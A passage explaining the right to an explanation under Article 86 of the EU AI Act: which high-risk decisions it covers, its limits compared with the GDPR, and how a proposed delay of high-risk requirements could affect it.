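The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a separate right to an explanation. Bordt and colleagues studied an earlier draft, which required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and concluded that it probably created no duty to explain. Article 86 of the final Act lets people affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems used for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental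 rights.

Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. But it doesn't require the explanation to describe the model's mechanism or use a particular method, and the organisation that made the decision writes it, so von Luxburg's objection still applies. Other laws can make exceptions to the right, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A borrower who is refused credit can use Article 86, but a patient whose scan a system misread usually can't, because the Act treats most diagnostic software as high-risk under its rules for medical devices and not under Annex III.

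Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. Delaying only those requirements would leave people with a right to an explanation before suppliers had to make their systems transparent enough for a bank or an employer to give a good one.
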